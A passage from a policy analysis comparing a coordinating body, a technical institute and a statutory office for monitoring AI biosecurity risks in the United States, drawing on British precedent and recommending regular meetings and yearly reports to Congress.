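| Speed | Can meet within weeks | Takes months to recruit, then can run a test in days or weeks | May take years to pass, then months to staff |
| Expertise | Borrows it from agencies | Employs its own testers | Depends on its budget and its freedom to hire |
| Access to information | Whatever members and companies choose to share | Deep access to models, but little to DNA orders or intelligence | Whatever the law grants, possibly including a right to demand it |
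| Durability | Lasts as long as the White House is interested | Lasts while it has money, though its name and leaders may change | Only Congress can abolish it, but a president can neglect it |
| Accountability | To the White House | To its parent department, and to the public if it publishes | To Congress, through reports and hearings |

The evidence is mixed on whether a statute makes an arrangement last longer, which is the usual argument for having one. Congress created the White House's pandemic preparedness office by law in 2022, but the White House still removed all its staff after Trump returned to office. The British strategy, which has no statute of its own, began under a Conservative government and continued under Labour. Its regular meetings and published commitments probably helped, because the new ministers inherited work that was already under way. The strategy has been more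 stable than a British expert council on biosecurity, which the government set up in 2023 and, as the UK government's *UK Biosecurity Leadership Council* records, renamed in January 2025 as a panel on responsible innovation.

The advantage of a statute is clearer for access to information, because only a law can give the monitoring group a lasting right to company data. None of the bills in the table would create that right. Some developers might accept such a law. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency, according to the Congressional Research Service.

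The designs would fix different weaknesses in the monitoring group. Running it like the British strategy would give it a leader, a timetable and a yearly report. This would take up part of the time of perhaps two or three staff and a senior official, and OSTP could no longer neglect the work unnoticed. The group would still depend on the information others chose to share with it.

A stronger technical institute would give the group evidence that did not come from AI companies. It would need far more money than CAISI receives now and would have to compete with those companies for staff. It would still need their permission to test unreleased models, and no agency would have to act on its results.

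A statutory office could have a legal right to information and a duty to answer to Congress. But creating one would take time, and there is a risk that definitions written in 2027 would not fit the AI systems of 2030. S. 3741 reduces that risk for DNA screening by leaving the details to rules that officials must review every two years, and a law on AI monitoring could do the same.

OSTP could use both a coordinating body and a technical institute, as Britain already does, and the United States has the beginnings of each. The quickest improvement would be to give the monitoring group British-style meetings and reports, with CAISI doing the testing. Congress could then pass a short law requiring the group to report every year, instead of creating a new office. If Congress takes up S. 3952 again, it could also let the AI centre share confidential biological results with named agencies that have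 agreed to protect them.
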